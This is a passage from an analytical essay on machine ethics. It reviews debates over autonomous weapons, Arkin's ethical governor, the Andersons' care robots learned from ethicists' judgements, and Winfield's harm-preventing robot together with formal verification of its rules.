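Noel Sharkey, a British roboticist and a leading campaigner against autonomous weapons, thought this likely. In *The Evitability of Autonomous Robot Warfare* (2012), he argued that robots can't see well enough to tell combatants from civilians, especially when fighters don't wear uniforms. Better cameras would solve only part of the problem, because the laws of war define a civilian roughly as anyone who is not a combatant, and a programmer can't turn that into a test. To recognise that a man with a rifle is guarding his goats,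 for example, a robot would have to understand what he is doing and why.

Arkin replies that robots need only be better than soldiers, not perfect. He expected that better sensors and shared data from many viewpoints would eventually make this possible, and he proposed using robots alongside soldiers in narrow kinds of mission rather than as a general replacement. In 2013 he supported a moratorium on such weapons until they could meet this standard, but not an outright ban. His reply is reasonable for identification, because an engineer could in principle test a robot and a soldier on the same cases and count their mistakes.

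It works less well for Sharkey's objection about proportionality. He distinguished choosing the least harmful weapon, which he considered fairly easy, from deciding whether the attack is worth the harm. Arkin's harm estimator does the first. The second requires someone to compare civilian lives with military advantage, and Sharkey pointed out that there is no agreed measure for this. The governor relies on a level of military necessity that people have assigned to the target, so they have already made much of the comparison. Arkin could fairly answer that commanders have no formula either, but a commander can reconsider when an unexpected school bus appears, whereas the robot can only use the value it has. In 2026 the UN human rights office was still questioning whether machines could make the complex assessments the law requires (News, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*,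 2026).

In *On Banning Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2012), Asaro objected that people have a duty not to hand the decision to kill to a machine, however well it performs. The laws of war, like a criminal trial, presuppose that a human weighs the particular case, and he regarded a killing without that judgement as arbitrary even if the target was lawful. His argument extends Moor's point about competence from choosing meals to killing.

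The lawyers Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher replied in *Out of the Loop* (2013) that people do make the decision, since they set the limits within which the weapon works and choose when to launch it. The dispute is then whether a decision about a type of target, made hours earlier, counts as a judgement about the person who dies. According to A News, the operator of an autonomous weapon may not know exactly what it will strike, or when and where. A gunner who shells a distant position may not know exactly whom he will hit either, so Asaro needs to explain why artillery is acceptable. Perhaps the difference is that the gunner at least chooses the place and the time.

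Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser raised a different objection in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (2015). They first argued that moral judgement cannot be reduced to rules, so a machine that follows rules will sometimes get things wrong. They then asked what would follow if a machine could always get them right. They described a soldier who joins the army because he wants to kill people of another race, but who obeys the laws of war perfectly. Most people would think it wrong to send him if an ordinary soldier could go instead, even though both would kill the same enemies, so the fault must lie in his reasons. They also considered a soldier with no moral feelings and thought a robot was similar, because neither can act for the right reasons.

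Arkin had already taken a different view on both points. He and his colleagues considered the laws of war and rules of engagement clear enough for fairly simple logic to handle, and left deeper moral reasoning to fields such as healthcare. They also claimed that a robot that strictly obeys these laws "does indeed exhibit compassion", because much of the compassion is already in the laws. The example of the racist soldier calls this claim into question, since he obeys the same laws without any compassion.

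The philosopher Michael Robillard replied more directly in *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* (2018). He argued that if a robot is a genuine agent, it can be responsible for what it does. If it isn't, its behaviour carries out decisions that people made when they designed and deployed it, and the reasons to examine are those people's. The second view fits Arkin's governor better, and it makes a robot more like an elaborate set of standing orders than a racist soldier.

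Even if Robillard is wrong, the objection is only one reason against using such robots, and other reasons could outweigh it. If robots would kill far fewer civilians, it would be hard to explain to the families of civilians killed by soldiers that the soldiers had at least acted for better reasons. The argument therefore depends on how the robots would perform, which the simulations do not show.

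Governments have not settled the matter either. In Geneva in November 2026, the countries in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that covers arms such as mines and blinding lasers, agreed to spend two years developing an international instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. They left open whether it will be binding, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). The text uses "develop" because some delegations objected to "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. About 100 countries had backed regulation of weapons with little or no human oversight, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed it, according to Africanews' *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'* (2026). The International Committee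 of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. It wants states to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people directly.

### Governors for care robots and robot arms

Arkin expected his design to be useful outside war, and his group later adapted it for people with Parkinson's disease and their caregivers. The disease can stiffen the muscles of the face, so a caregiver may think a patient is cold or uninterested when he is neither. In *An Intervening Ethical Governor for a Robot Mediator in Patient-Caregiver Relationships* (2017), Jaeeun Shim, Arkin and Michael Pettinati described a small robot that watches the patient and caregiver and steps in when the dignity of either is at risk, for example when one starts shouting.

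The rules are again obligations and prohibitions, but inaction is no longer a safe default. An armed robot can avoid killing anyone by doing nothing, but a mediator fails if it does nothing while a caregiver humiliates a patient. It can also fail by interrupting too often or by treating an ordinary family argument as abuse. No convention specifies when it should intervene, so its designers had to rely on medical knowledge and expert advice.

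Arkin's later work moved further away from a single set of rules. Chen, Surendran and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Ethical Robotic Behavior in Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios*, describe a project involving Arkin to build a robot that can switch between ethical theories. They asked 100 members of the public and 22 ethics experts about two kinds of deception: deceiving a frustrated older adult to keep them sorting their pills, and letting a frustrated child win at Connect Four. The public gave their own opinions, while the experts answered according to each of five moral theories.

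When the adult had sorted half the pills wrongly and the child had lost five games in a row, the public's answers, and the experts' answers under four of the five theories, were significantly stricter about deceiving the adult. This is unsurprising, because mixing up pills can kill people. When each had made one mistake, only the answers under the ethics of care, which emphasises relationships and dependence, differed significantly. But that result depends on very few experts. Its p-value is 0.03125, which the test gives when six experts answer differently for the two cases, all in the same direction. The p-value for Kantian ethics is 0.0625, which corresponds to five such experts. One expert could therefore account for the difference between the two theories. A larger survey could fix this problem, but somebody would still have to decide which theory the robot should switch to, and when.

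Batzorig and colleagues include newer systems in the same line of work. One is GRACE, which separates reasoning about norms from the pursuit of the robot's goals so that people can inspect and challenge that reasoning. Others are *neuro-symbolic* governors, which combine a learned model with explicit rules.

Aueawatthanaphisut and Aueawatthanaphisut (2026), in *A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control in Autonomous Robotic* *Manipulation*, describe one for robot arms. A small language model reads a written description of the task and estimates the probability that it is unacceptable. It learned to do this from a collection of sentences about acceptable and unacceptable behaviour. The governor then calculates a risk score:

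risk = 0.6 × probability of "unacceptable" + 0.2 × uncertainty + 0.2 × variance

Uncertainty here is 1 minus the larger of the probabilities of "acceptable" and "unacceptable", and the variance measures how far apart those probabilities are. If the score is below a threshold, the arm carries out the task. Otherwise it moves to a safe resting position.

The formula is simpler than it looks. The two probabilities add up to 1, so all three terms depend on a single number, and the score always rises with the probability of "unacceptable". A threshold on the score is therefore equivalent to a threshold on that probability. For example, a score of 0.4 corresponds to a probability of 0.5. The extra terms move the threshold but add no information, and the variance term partly cancels the uncertainty term, because the variance is largest when one of the probabilities is closest to 1.

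The model classified about 73% of the descriptions correctly. It wrongly accepted 419 of 1,285 unacceptable descriptions, or about a third, and wrongly rejected 324 of 1,497 acceptable ones, or about a fifth. These results don't fit Aueawatthanaphisut and Aueawatthanaphisut's description of the governor as a conservative safety filter, since a conservative filter would wrongly reject more often than it wrongly accepted. A lower threshold would catch more unacceptable tasks but also stop more harmless ones, and they don't give the threshold they used. They also report that the model's error on new examples rose during training while its error on the training examples fell, a sign that it was memorising the training examples.

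They tested the newer governor on simulated task descriptions and leave trials with real robots to future work. It judges only the description, so "hand over the knife" gets the same score whether the person reaching for it is a cook or a toddler. They acknowledge this limit and expect other safety controls to deal with what is in front of the arm. Arkin's governor took the robot's surroundings into account, and when it blocked an attack, it could show the commander which rule applied. The newer one covers far more kinds of task, but when it stops the arm, it gives the supervisor only a score as an explanation.

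## A care robot that learns principles from ethicists' judgements

Arkin could take most of his rules from the laws of war, but no treaty covers how often a care robot may remind a patient to take her pills, so its designers have to find norms elsewhere. Since the mid-2000s, the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson and the computer scientist Michael Anderson have used the judgements of ethicists. Ethicists decide particular cases, a program learns a general principle from their decisions, and a robot ranks its possible actions by that principle. The method is a hybrid of top-down and bottom-up design.

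Their first program, JEREMY, was named after the utilitarian Jeremy Bentham. It asked its user how much pleasure or displeasure each action would bring to each person, on a scale from −2 to 2, and how likely this was. It multiplied the two numbers, added up the results and recommended the action with the highest total, so it had no duties to balance. Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006) explain in *An Approach to Computing Ethics* that they moved on because most ethicists reject the theory behind it, which could permit killing one unimportant person to save five important ones.

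The Andersons turned to the philosopher W. D. Ross, who proposed seven *prima facie* duties, including duties to keep promises, do good and avoid harm. A prima facie duty binds unless a weightier duty conflicts with it in a particular case. Ross left the weighing to intuition. The Andersons thought this would let people justify whatever they already wanted to do, and they wanted a program to supply a procedure for deciding which duty is weightier.

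### Four cases and eighteen answers

Anderson and colleagues built MedEthEx, a program that advises on a single dilemma. A competent adult has refused a treatment, and a healthcare worker must either accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. The relevant duties are to prevent harm, to do good and to respect the patient's autonomy.

Each action gets a whole number from −2 (a serious violation) to +2 (full satisfaction) for each duty. For example, an action that would probably prevent severe harm scores +2 on harm, and one that would probably let it happen scores −2. Trying again always scores −1 on autonomy. Accepting the refusal scores +2 if the patient's decision is fully autonomous, meaning the patient understands the situation and is free of outside pressure and internal constraints such as pain or irrational fear. Otherwise it scores +1.

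This leaves 18 possible cases, with three levels of harm at stake, three levels of benefit and two of autonomy. Anderson and colleagues trained the program on four of them, with answers based on the work of two bioethicists, Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, and on the views of the project's own ethicist. The scores are in the order harm, benefit, autonomy:

| The patient refuses | Try again | Accept | Right answer |
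| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. A life-saving antibiotic, because of long-standing religious beliefs | +2, +2, −1 | −2, −2, +2 | Accept |
| 2. Medicine that would ease the symptoms of a virus, because of false rumours that it is unsafe | 0, +1, −1 | 0, −1, +1 | Accept |
| 3. Chemotherapy that would give him a few more months, because he has convinced himself that he has no cancer | +1, +1, −1 | −1, −1, +1 | Try again |
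| 4. Safe surgery to remove a large growth from his face, because of depression | 0, +2, −1 | 0, −2, +1 | Try again |

The program then uses *inductive logic programming*, a technique for learning general rules from positive and negative examples. It subtracts the scores of the wrong action from those of the right one and looks for rules that fit all the resulting differences but none of their opposites. From these four cases, it learned that one action is preferable to another if any of the following is true:

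- it scores at least 3 points higher on autonomy;
- it scores at most 1 point lower on harm, 3 lower on benefit and 1 lower on autonomy;
- it scores at least 1 point higher on harm and at most 2 lower on autonomy;
- it scores at least 3 points higher on benefit and at most 2 lower on autonomy.

In the antibiotic case, Accept scores 4 points lower than Try Again on harm (−2 against +2), 4 lower on benefit and 3 higher on autonomy. Accept meets the first condition, so it is preferable. Try Again scores 3 lower on autonomy, which is too low to meet any of the conditions. MedEthEx therefore advises the worker to accept the refusal, although the patient will probably die.

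Suppose instead that the worker suspects the patient is under pressure from his family. The decision is then not fully autonomous, and the autonomy score for Accept drops from +2 to +1. Try Again is now only 2 points lower on autonomy, so it meets the third condition, and the program's advice changes from Accept to Try Again. The program weighs the duties, but its advice here depends on a person's judgement of whether the patient's decision is really his own.

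Working through all 18 cases by hand gives Accept in eleven and Try Again in seven. The worker should accept every fully autonomous refusal, and challenge any other refusal if harm or a large benefit is at stake. This principle is plausible, but getting it from four examples is less remarkable than it sounds, because the antibiotic case is the hardest one in which to accept a refusal. If accepting is right even when the patient will die, it is right for every fully autonomous refusal with less at stake, so this one example settles half of the 18 cases.

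Anderson and colleagues chose logical rules because they found that giving each duty a weight, as Batzorig and colleagues do with norms, could not capture the ethicists' judgements. Two of the four cases show why. In the chemotherapy case, trying again gains 2 points on harm and 2 on benefit and loses 2 on autonomy, so the combined weight of harm and benefit must exceed the weight of autonomy. But in the antibiotic case, three times the weight of autonomy must exceed four times the combined weight of harm and benefit, and no positive weights meet both requirements.

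This result depends on the scale, however. If accepting a fully autonomous refusal scored 10 instead of 2, weights of 0.9 for harm, 0.9 for benefit and 1 for autonomy would give the right answer in all four cases. Choosing the size of the numbers is therefore part of the moral judgement.

### From adviser to robot

MedEthEx only advised people. In *Robot Be Good*, a 2010 article in Scientific American, the Andersons described what they believed was the first robot to apply a learned principle to its own actions. The robot, a small humanoid called Nao made by the French company Aldebaran, reminded patients to take their medicine.

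An overseer, usually a doctor, tells the robot when the medicine is due, how much harm could result from missing it and how many hours that harm would take to develop. The doctor gives the same information about the expected benefit. The robot uses this to update its scores as time passes. At first, reminding the patient again would violate his autonomy for little gain, so the robot waits. It reminds him once the principle ranks reminding above not reminding, and e-mails the doctor only when he could come to harm or lose considerable benefit.

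According to Scientific American, the robot's principle is to challenge a patient's decision whenever accepting it would fail to prevent harm or would severely violate the duty to promote his welfare. This is close to the principle that MedEthEx learned, but it no longer makes an exception for fully autonomous refusals. The robot assumes that the patient is a competent adult, and the doctor's input doesn't include reasons he might refuse. It would presumably keep reminding the man with religious objections to antibiotics and then report him to his doctor. This may do little damage, since the doctor could still respect his wishes. But ethicists judged his reasons decisive in the original case, and the robot cannot take them into account.

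The Andersons also imagined a more capable robot called EthEl, which would fetch books, carry messages and call nurses in a home for older people. They later built some of this with the roboticist Vincent Berenz. *A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot* (Anderson, Anderson and Berenz, 2018) reports both a simulated and a physical version. An outside account, *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018), describes a simulated Nao with six possible actions.

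This robot has seven duties. Anderson, Anderson and Berenz (2017), in *Toward Ethical Autonomous Systems*, give an example of its scores at one moment. Three duties (to prevent harm, immobility and a lack of interaction) scored 0 for every action, which leaves four:

| Action | Honour commitments | Stay ready for work | Do good | Respect autonomy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Charge its battery | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
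| Remind the patient | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Engage with the patient | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Warn the patient | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Notify the overseer | −1 | 0 | −1 | −2 |
| Look for a task | −1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |

The robot compares the actions in pairs, sorts them by its principle and carries out the top one, which here is to remind the patient. If it only added up each action's scores, charging, reminding and looking for a task would tie at −1. Reminding ranks first because, under the principle, the commitment to the patient matters more than either a full battery or a chance to be useful.

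Arkin's governor only checked proposals from another program, whereas the Andersons' robot uses its principle to choose among all its actions. The principle can therefore also lead it to help someone. Anderson and Anderson (2015), in *Toward Ensuring Ethical Behavior from Autonomous Systems*, consider this the main advantage of their approach, since behaving well also involves doing good. The robot can also explain a choice by showing how two actions compared on each duty and which part of the principle decided between them. Its designers can trace that part back to the cases it came from.

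### The Ethical Turing Test

MedEthEx had a fixed list of duties. Its successor, GenEth, builds the list in conversation with an ethicist. Anderson and Anderson (2014) illustrate this in *GenEth* with a car that can take control from its driver. The ethicist enters a case, says which action is right and names the features that matter. GenEth infers a duty to maximise a feature if it is present in the right action, and a duty to minimise it if it is present in the wrong one.

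The program starts with a principle under which every action is preferable to every other. It then raises the minimum scores until the principle gives no wrong answers, and adds another rule whenever raising them would exclude a right answer. If two cases have identical scores but opposite answers, the ethicist has to add a feature or widen the scale to tell them apart. For instance, the case of a driver speeding to a hospital led the ethicist to add the speed limit and imminent harm to people as features.

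To evaluate the results, Anderson and Anderson adapted Alan Turing's test of machine intelligence. They gave five ethicists, one of whom worked on the project, 28 multiple-choice questions about dilemmas and counted how often their answers matched those of the program, GenEth. The questions covered medication reminders, refusals of treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. Of the 140 answers, 123 (88%) matched GenEth's, and on each question a majority of the ethicists agreed with the program.

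The project's own ethicist agreed with GenEth on all 28 questions, and the other four agreed on 25, 25, 24 and 21. Without the project's ethicist, the rate is 95 of 112, or 85%, which is still high. The bigger problem is that 17 of the 28 questions were cases GenEth had been trained on. Its principles fit those cases by design, so these questions can only show whether other ethicists share the verdicts GenEth was given. Only the other 11 test whether it can handle a new case, and the overall figure of 88% combines both kinds of question.

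Anderson and Anderson thought they could raise agreement among the ethicists by rewording the questions to bring out the relevant ethical features. They probably could, but this would also encourage the ethicists to judge each case by GenEth's list of duties. If the list left something out, the reworded questions would make that harder to notice.

### What counts as agreement

The Andersons consistently defend ethicists' judgements as a safe basis for a robot's conduct. They think ethicists agree about many particular cases even when they disagree about theory, and that people will agree more easily on how machines should treat us than on how we should treat each other. When ethicists disagree about a case, the Andersons think machines should not decide it. An advisory program can pass such a case to its user, and a care robot can call a nurse.

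This restriction is sensible and rules out many of the worst uses, but its effect depends on what counts as agreement. All five ethicists sided with GenEth on 17 of the 28 questions, so a robot that could act only on unanimous judgements would have to leave the other 11 to people. Anderson and Anderson treat a majority as a consensus, which is a much weaker standard because three of the five ethicists would be enough.

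The most contested subject was refusals of treatment, the dilemma the Andersons had started with. One reason they gave in 2006 for choosing medicine was that its ethicists agreed more than those in other fields. By 2014 they were describing this dilemma as so sensitive that a machine was unlikely to handle it. They deserve credit for being willing to give it up, but the change also shows that experts can seem to agree until someone consults more of them.

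The restriction is also hard to reconcile with the purpose of learning a principle, which is to decide cases that nobody has judged. MedEthEx learned from four cases and answered eighteen. Anderson and Anderson call such answers provisional, but a robot alone with a patient has to act on them. Ethicists could check all eighteen answers in advance, but not every answer a robot might reach with seven duties and constantly changing scores.

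Agreement among ethicists may also reflect a narrow range of views. None of the judges in the test took part as a patient or a nurse, and either might object to something an ethicist overlooks. In *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (2019), the Andersons argue that people evolved to favour themselves and their own group, and that a machine could avoid this bias. A machine could avoid having interests of its own, but if the ethicists who train it share a bias, it will learn that bias from their answers.

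According to *Representation, Justification and Explanation in a Value Driven Agent* (2018), their method requires the ethicists to agree not only on which action is right, but also on which features of a case matter and how far each action satisfies or violates the duties. Two ethicists could both tell the doctor to try again with the chemotherapy patient, one because he will die sooner and the other because he is deceiving himself. The program would learn different things from them even though they recommended the same action.

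GenEth can find a missing feature while an ethicist is entering cases, because the scores will eventually contradict each other, but this check isn't available once the robot is at work. Suppose a resident refuses her pills because they make her too drowsy to talk to her daughter, who visits in an hour. She could explain this to a nurse in one sentence, but the robot has scores for harm and autonomy and none for the visit, so it will treat her like anyone else who refuses the same pills.

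*Do Machines Have Prima Facie Duties?* raises a more basic objection to using several duties at all. It argues that a care machine may eventually need only one, which is to make sure that expected welfare is good enough. It also argues that the Andersons beg the question when they reject utilitarianism for not allowing exceptions, since a utilitarian doesn't accept that the exceptions are needed. That criticism is fair, but a single duty would not make the robot much easier to build, because somebody would still have to decide how a dull afternoon compares with a missed pill and how much welfare is enough.

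### Other sources of norms

Ethicists are a small group, and some researchers have looked for norms among the public instead. In 2005, according to Scientific American, Rafal Rzepka and Kenji Araki of Hokkaido University proposed searching the web for what people had considered acceptable and using statistics to answer new questions.

The best-known attempt is Delphi, a language model that the Allen Institute for AI released in 2021. Its developers trained it on about 1.7 million moral judgements, largely from crowd workers, and it gave a short verdict on almost any action a user typed in. It rated helping a friend as good but helping a friend spread fake news as bad. Users soon found that they could change some verdicts from bad to good by adding that the action would make everyone happy.

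Delphi could respond to far more situations than GenEth, including the drowsy resident's. But nobody could trace its verdicts to a rule and a handful of cases, so it was hard to tell whether a verdict reflected the situation or just the way it was worded. Its developers tested it on written descriptions, not on a robot. Even verdicts that matched what most people find acceptable could still be wrong. GRACE is closer to the Andersons' approach in that its reasoning about norms can be inspected.

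Ethicists and crowds both give one set of answers for everybody, but Ramanayake and Nallur (2024) argue that a robot should suit the place where it works. They cite evidence that ethical requirements vary from place to place, even within a region. Their design, inspired by virtue ethics, gives the robot a character that people can tune, so the same machine could, for example, be more protective in one care home and more deferential in another. They demonstrated it on a simulated elder-care robot in one ethically difficult situation.

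Tuning makes it easier to fit a robot to its surroundings, but it leaves the moral decision to whoever does the tuning. If this is the manager of the home, the residents may get a robot that suits the staff. Each resident could instead choose the robot's settings for herself, which seems right for something like reminders, where the choice mainly affects her. This works less well in a shared room. In the Andersons' own example, two residents want to watch different programmes, and the robot has only one television remote to give out. It gives the remote to the woman who missed her programme the day before, and explains to the other resident that this is fair. If each of them had set the robot to put her own wishes first, it would need a further norm to choose between their settings, and neither resident could fairly set that norm alone.

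### Testing a learned principle

An engineer could test much of the Andersons' robot in the ordinary way. She could check that it calculates its scores correctly from the doctor's input, always carries out the top-ranked action and sends its e-mails on time. She could also check the principle itself for contradictions, because the scores are small whole numbers and a computer can go through every combination.

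Such a check would find a serious fault in GenEth's example for assisted driving. Anderson and Anderson derived that principle from six cases. One of its rules makes an action preferable if it scores at least 1 point higher on staying in lane, whatever else it does. Another makes an action preferable if it scores at least 1 point higher on preventing imminent harm to people. Suppose a pedestrian steps into the road and the driver swerves into an empty lane to avoid her. If the car took control and steered back, it would stay in its lane and hit her. The first rule makes taking control preferable to leaving the driver alone, and the second makes leaving the driver alone preferable. The two actions therefore tie, and the Andersons' method lets the machine choose either.

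They present the principle as an illustration and expect further cases to refine it, as this one would. The principle is still consistent with all six of its training cases, but the learning method guarantees no consistency beyond them. The engineer's check could list every conflict of this type before the car left the factory, but it could not show her how to resolve them. The answer is obvious for the pedestrian, but she would have to go back to the ethicists for cases such as a driver who speeds to get a passenger with a broken arm to hospital.

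Once the ethicists had settled every conflict, she could measure how often the machine's choices matched their answers, and with enough work she might reach 100%. That score would show only that the machine follows the ethicists. Anderson and colleagues mention that medicine had only recently moved away from a paternalistic model, in which the doctor decides and the patient complies. A robot trained on expert judgements from that earlier period could have passed the same tests, and its log would not have recorded a failure when it overrode a patient who was sure of what she wanted.

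## A robot that acts to prevent harm, and what verification proves about it

The Andersons' care robot relied on a doctor to specify how much harm a missed pill could do. That works for pills, but a robot that shares a room with people may have only seconds to detect that someone is about to get hurt. Winfield, Blum and Liu built a robot that predicts harm on its own (*Towards an Ethical Robot*, 2014). Its consequence engine simulates each possible action, predicts what would happen to the robot and anyone nearby, and passes the results to a simple rule. Winfield wanted a robot that would sometimes put itself at risk to help.

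### The least unsafe outcome for the human

Winfield and his co-authors explain the rule with an example in which a robot and a person are both heading for a hole. The engine scores the danger to each of them from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal), and a low-speed collision scores 4. The robot has four possible actions:

| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to human | Predicted result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
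| Ahead left | 0 | 10 | The robot is safe and the human falls in |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall in |
| Ahead right | 4 | 4 | The robot bumps into the human before she falls |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | The robot is safe and the human falls in |

If the human is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot picks an action that is safe for itself. Otherwise it picks the action that is least unsafe for the human. Here the human's score is 4 if the robot moves ahead right and 10 if it does anything else, where lower is safer, so the robot moves ahead right and gives up two actions that would have kept it perfectly safe. Winfield and colleagues note that this closely matches Asimov's first law, including the clause about harm through inaction.

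Adding the two scores would give the same answer here, because ahead right totals 8 and the other actions total 10 or 20. The methods can give different answers when a rescue would do more damage to the robot. If the collision scored 7 for the robot, ahead right would total 11, and a robot that added the scores would let the human fall. Under Winfield's rule, the robot would still save her. But it would also go into the hole to lower a person's danger from 1 to 0, which few owners would want. A smaller problem is that the rule as printed leaves out the robot's own score once the outcomes for the human differ. If two actions protected her equally well and one of them wrecked the robot, the rule would allow either.

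### Three trials with small robots

The team tested the idea on e-pucks, small wheeled robots, in an arena of 2.2 by 1.8 metres with a virtual hole 60 centimetres square. One e-puck was the ethical robot and a second stood in for the human. The stand-in could not detect the hole, but it swerved to avoid other robots, so the ethical robot could save it by moving into its path.

An e-puck is too small to run the simulator, so a laptop ran it over a wireless link, and overhead cameras tracked the robot and the stand-ins. The simulator ran about 600 times faster than real time, so every half second it could simulate the next 10 seconds for each of about 30 actions. Because there were so many actions, the team replaced the hand-written scores with a formula that steered the robot towards its goal and, more strongly, towards any stand-in in danger.

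In the first trial, the robot was alone, and it always avoided the hole and reached its goal. In the second, a stand-in for a person drove straight at the hole, and the robot left its route and intercepted it every time. The third trial had two stand-ins, which started at the same distance from the hole. Over 33 runs, the robot saved only one of them 16 times, both 3 times and neither 14 times.

The failures occurred because the robot sometimes "dithers", as Winfield explained in Robohub's *Experiments designing an ethical robot* (2014). It starts towards one stand-in, detects the other, changes course and reaches neither, even though it clearly has time to save one. The engine makes a new prediction every half second and keeps no record of the last one. This is useful with a single stand-in, because each prediction corrects errors in the one before, but it probably also explains the dithering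 with two, since nothing in the design makes the robot finish a rescue it has begun.

The successes came from noise. The stand-ins never started from exactly the same places or at exactly the same moment, so the engine sometimes detected danger to one of them first. The robot went to that one and occasionally had time to reach the other as well.

### Saved by chance

In the third trial, chance determined both which stand-in the robot saved and whether it saved either of them, and only the second seems objectionable. The two stand-ins had equal claims, and many people would consider a coin toss fair if two strangers were in the same position. But consequentialists, deontologists and virtue ethicists would presumably all agree that letting both fall is wrong when there is time to save one, so this is an engineering defect that can be identified without an ethicist. The robot saved 22 of the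 66 stand-ins. If it had picked one in each run and kept going toward it, it should have saved at least 33.

Even so, an engineer might struggle to record those 14 runs as service failures. The rule applies to one choice at a time, and the robot may have followed it every half second while two stand-ins drove into the hole. Somebody would first have to add a requirement about the whole run, such as saving at least one person whenever there is time.

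The team deliberately left out a rule for breaking ties. They thought ethicists should choose it, and they also wanted to see how the robot would handle a balanced dilemma. Some tie-breaks are moral choices. *The Robot's Dilemma* (Deng, 2015), a feature in Nature, asks whether the robot should save a child before an adult. Even a rule to save whoever the robot notices first would favor tall people if its sensors detected them sooner than short ones. But the engineers could have programmed the robot to finish any rescue it had started, and left ethicists to decide whom it should try to rescue first.

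A later design came close to this. In *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2017) gave humanoid Nao robots an ethical layer that overrides the robot's current target only if the best action scores at least 0.2 more than the next best. They added this margin so that noise in the scores would not make the robot switch needlessly between actions. The margin should stop a robot from dithering once it has set off, but taken literally, it could also stop the robot from setting off when two rescues tie, because neither would beat the other by 0.2. The problem could not arise in their four experiments, which used a single stand-in for a human. Dithering also isn't always fatal; Winfield's *Could we make a moral machine* describes a clip of Nao robots in which the "indecisive robot can save them both".

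The philosopher Rebecca Reilly-Cooper read the 2014 paper, and Robohub quotes her view that the robot can attend to "one kind of moral consideration", namely consequences. She distinguished this from the much stronger claim that it can choose the right action all things considered. Winfield called the robot an "ethical zombie" because it has to follow the harm-minimising rules in its code and can't justify its decisions afterwards, but he still considered it an explicit ethical agent in Moor's scheme.

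### Checking every case

Trials can reveal a fault, but 33 runs can't rule out others. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (Dennis, Fisher and Winfield, 2015) therefore uses *model checking*, a kind of formal verification in which a program checks whether a stated property holds in every possible run of a system or a model of it. Michael Fisher, a computer scientist then at the University of Liverpool, told Deng that people would be less afraid of robots if engineers could "analyse and prove the reasons for their actions".

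Their checker needed a Java program and a finite number of situations, so they rewrote the engine and moved the experiment to a five-by-five grid with a hole in the middle. The robot and two humans start in a column along one side. At each step, the robot can move to any square, and each human has a 50% chance of moving towards the hole.

The new engine also uses a stricter rule, which puts humans first and the robot second. It keeps the actions with the lowest danger score for humans, and from those, the ones with the lowest score for the robot. This stops the robot from wrecking itself needlessly, which the original rule allowed.

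Dennis and colleagues proved that the robot always reaches its goal. They could not prove that the humans never fall into the hole, because a human can fall in when the hole lies between them and the robot, and the robot cannot reach them in a straight line without falling in itself. Instead, they proved a weaker property for each of the two humans. If the robot believes that the human is in danger and that it has a safe path to them, then that human never falls in.

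In a separate probability calculation, the first human never falls in, but the second does with a probability of 0.71875 (23/32).

Both results are correct. The robot moves first, before either human's movement can signal danger, and always goes to the far corner because that is the closest it can safely get to its goal. Whenever both humans then move towards the hole together, the hole is between the robot and the second human, so the robot has no safe path and the property requires nothing of it. Dennis and colleagues say that this is an artefact of the set-up and that they would not otherwise expect the property to hold for both humans. The grid never produced the dilemma in which the real robot had failed. The theorem shows that the robot saves everyone it can safely reach, but a reader would not learn from it that one of the two people usually falls.

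They then tested the engine without the grid, in an environment that offered it four unnamed actions. Each action could have any combination of four predicted outcomes: the human falls, the robot falls, the human is in a collision, and the robot is in a collision. That makes 16 combinations for each action and 65,536 for all four, and the checker covered every one. It proved that the engine selects an action that drops the human into the hole only if every other action would do the same, and one that drops the robot into the hole only if every other action would either do that too or harm the human.

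This is a better result because it doesn't depend on where anyone is standing, but it concerns predicted outcomes. The e-puck's simulator modelled a stand-in as continuing in a straight line at its current speed, and people often don't move that way. The theorem will still be true if a simulator wrongly predicts that a woman will stop at the edge and the robot therefore leaves her to fall.

The proof also covered only the rewritten engine, not the software that had driven the e-pucks, which chose actions by a weighted sum. In *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, Bremner, Dennis and colleagues (2019) narrowed this gap by running a new decision module on a Nao robot, translating that module into a form the model checker could process, and verifying it. They describe the result as the first robot controller of its kind with formally verified ethical reasoning.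 The module compares actions one criterion at a time instead of giving each a single score, partly because arbitrary numbers create too many cases for a model checker and partly so that people can follow the reasoning in the robot's log. They accept that nobody can show that a robot in an unpredictable world always does the right thing, and aim instead to show that it acts "for the right reasons".

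### A proof about a ranking

The reasons are right only in the sense that they match a ranking the designers supplied. If someone reversed the ranking to put the robot before the humans, the engine would let a person fall into the hole to spare the robot a bump. Dennis and colleagues could then use the same method to give an equally sound proof that it always does so.

The scores also contain moral judgements that the proof does not examine. The engine adds up the outcomes for all the humans involved. In the original example, three collisions score 12 and one fall scores 10, so the robot would let one person fall into a dangerous hole to avoid bumping into three others. Most people would consider this absurd. The theorem about the hole does not rule it out, because each action in the test environment could result in at most one fall and one collision for humans. An engineer could find the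 problem by extending the test to crowds, but she would recognise it as a problem only because she already thinks a fall is worse than any number of bumps.

Dennis and colleagues list several limits of their engine. It cannot give the robot's destruction more weight than a minor risk to a person. It evaluates an outcome the same way in every context. They think this is too simple for homes, where a robot may have to weigh privacy against reporting a problem. The engine evaluates only the next action, so it may choose one after which every option is bad. It also relies on ethical priorities that somebody else has already settled.

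*Formal Raising*, a 2026 paper that applies such checks throughout an AI system's development, includes the same qualification when it describes related work by Dennis. It says formal verification can establish that a system picks the most ethical plan available "according to a specified policy".

### Choosing what to prove

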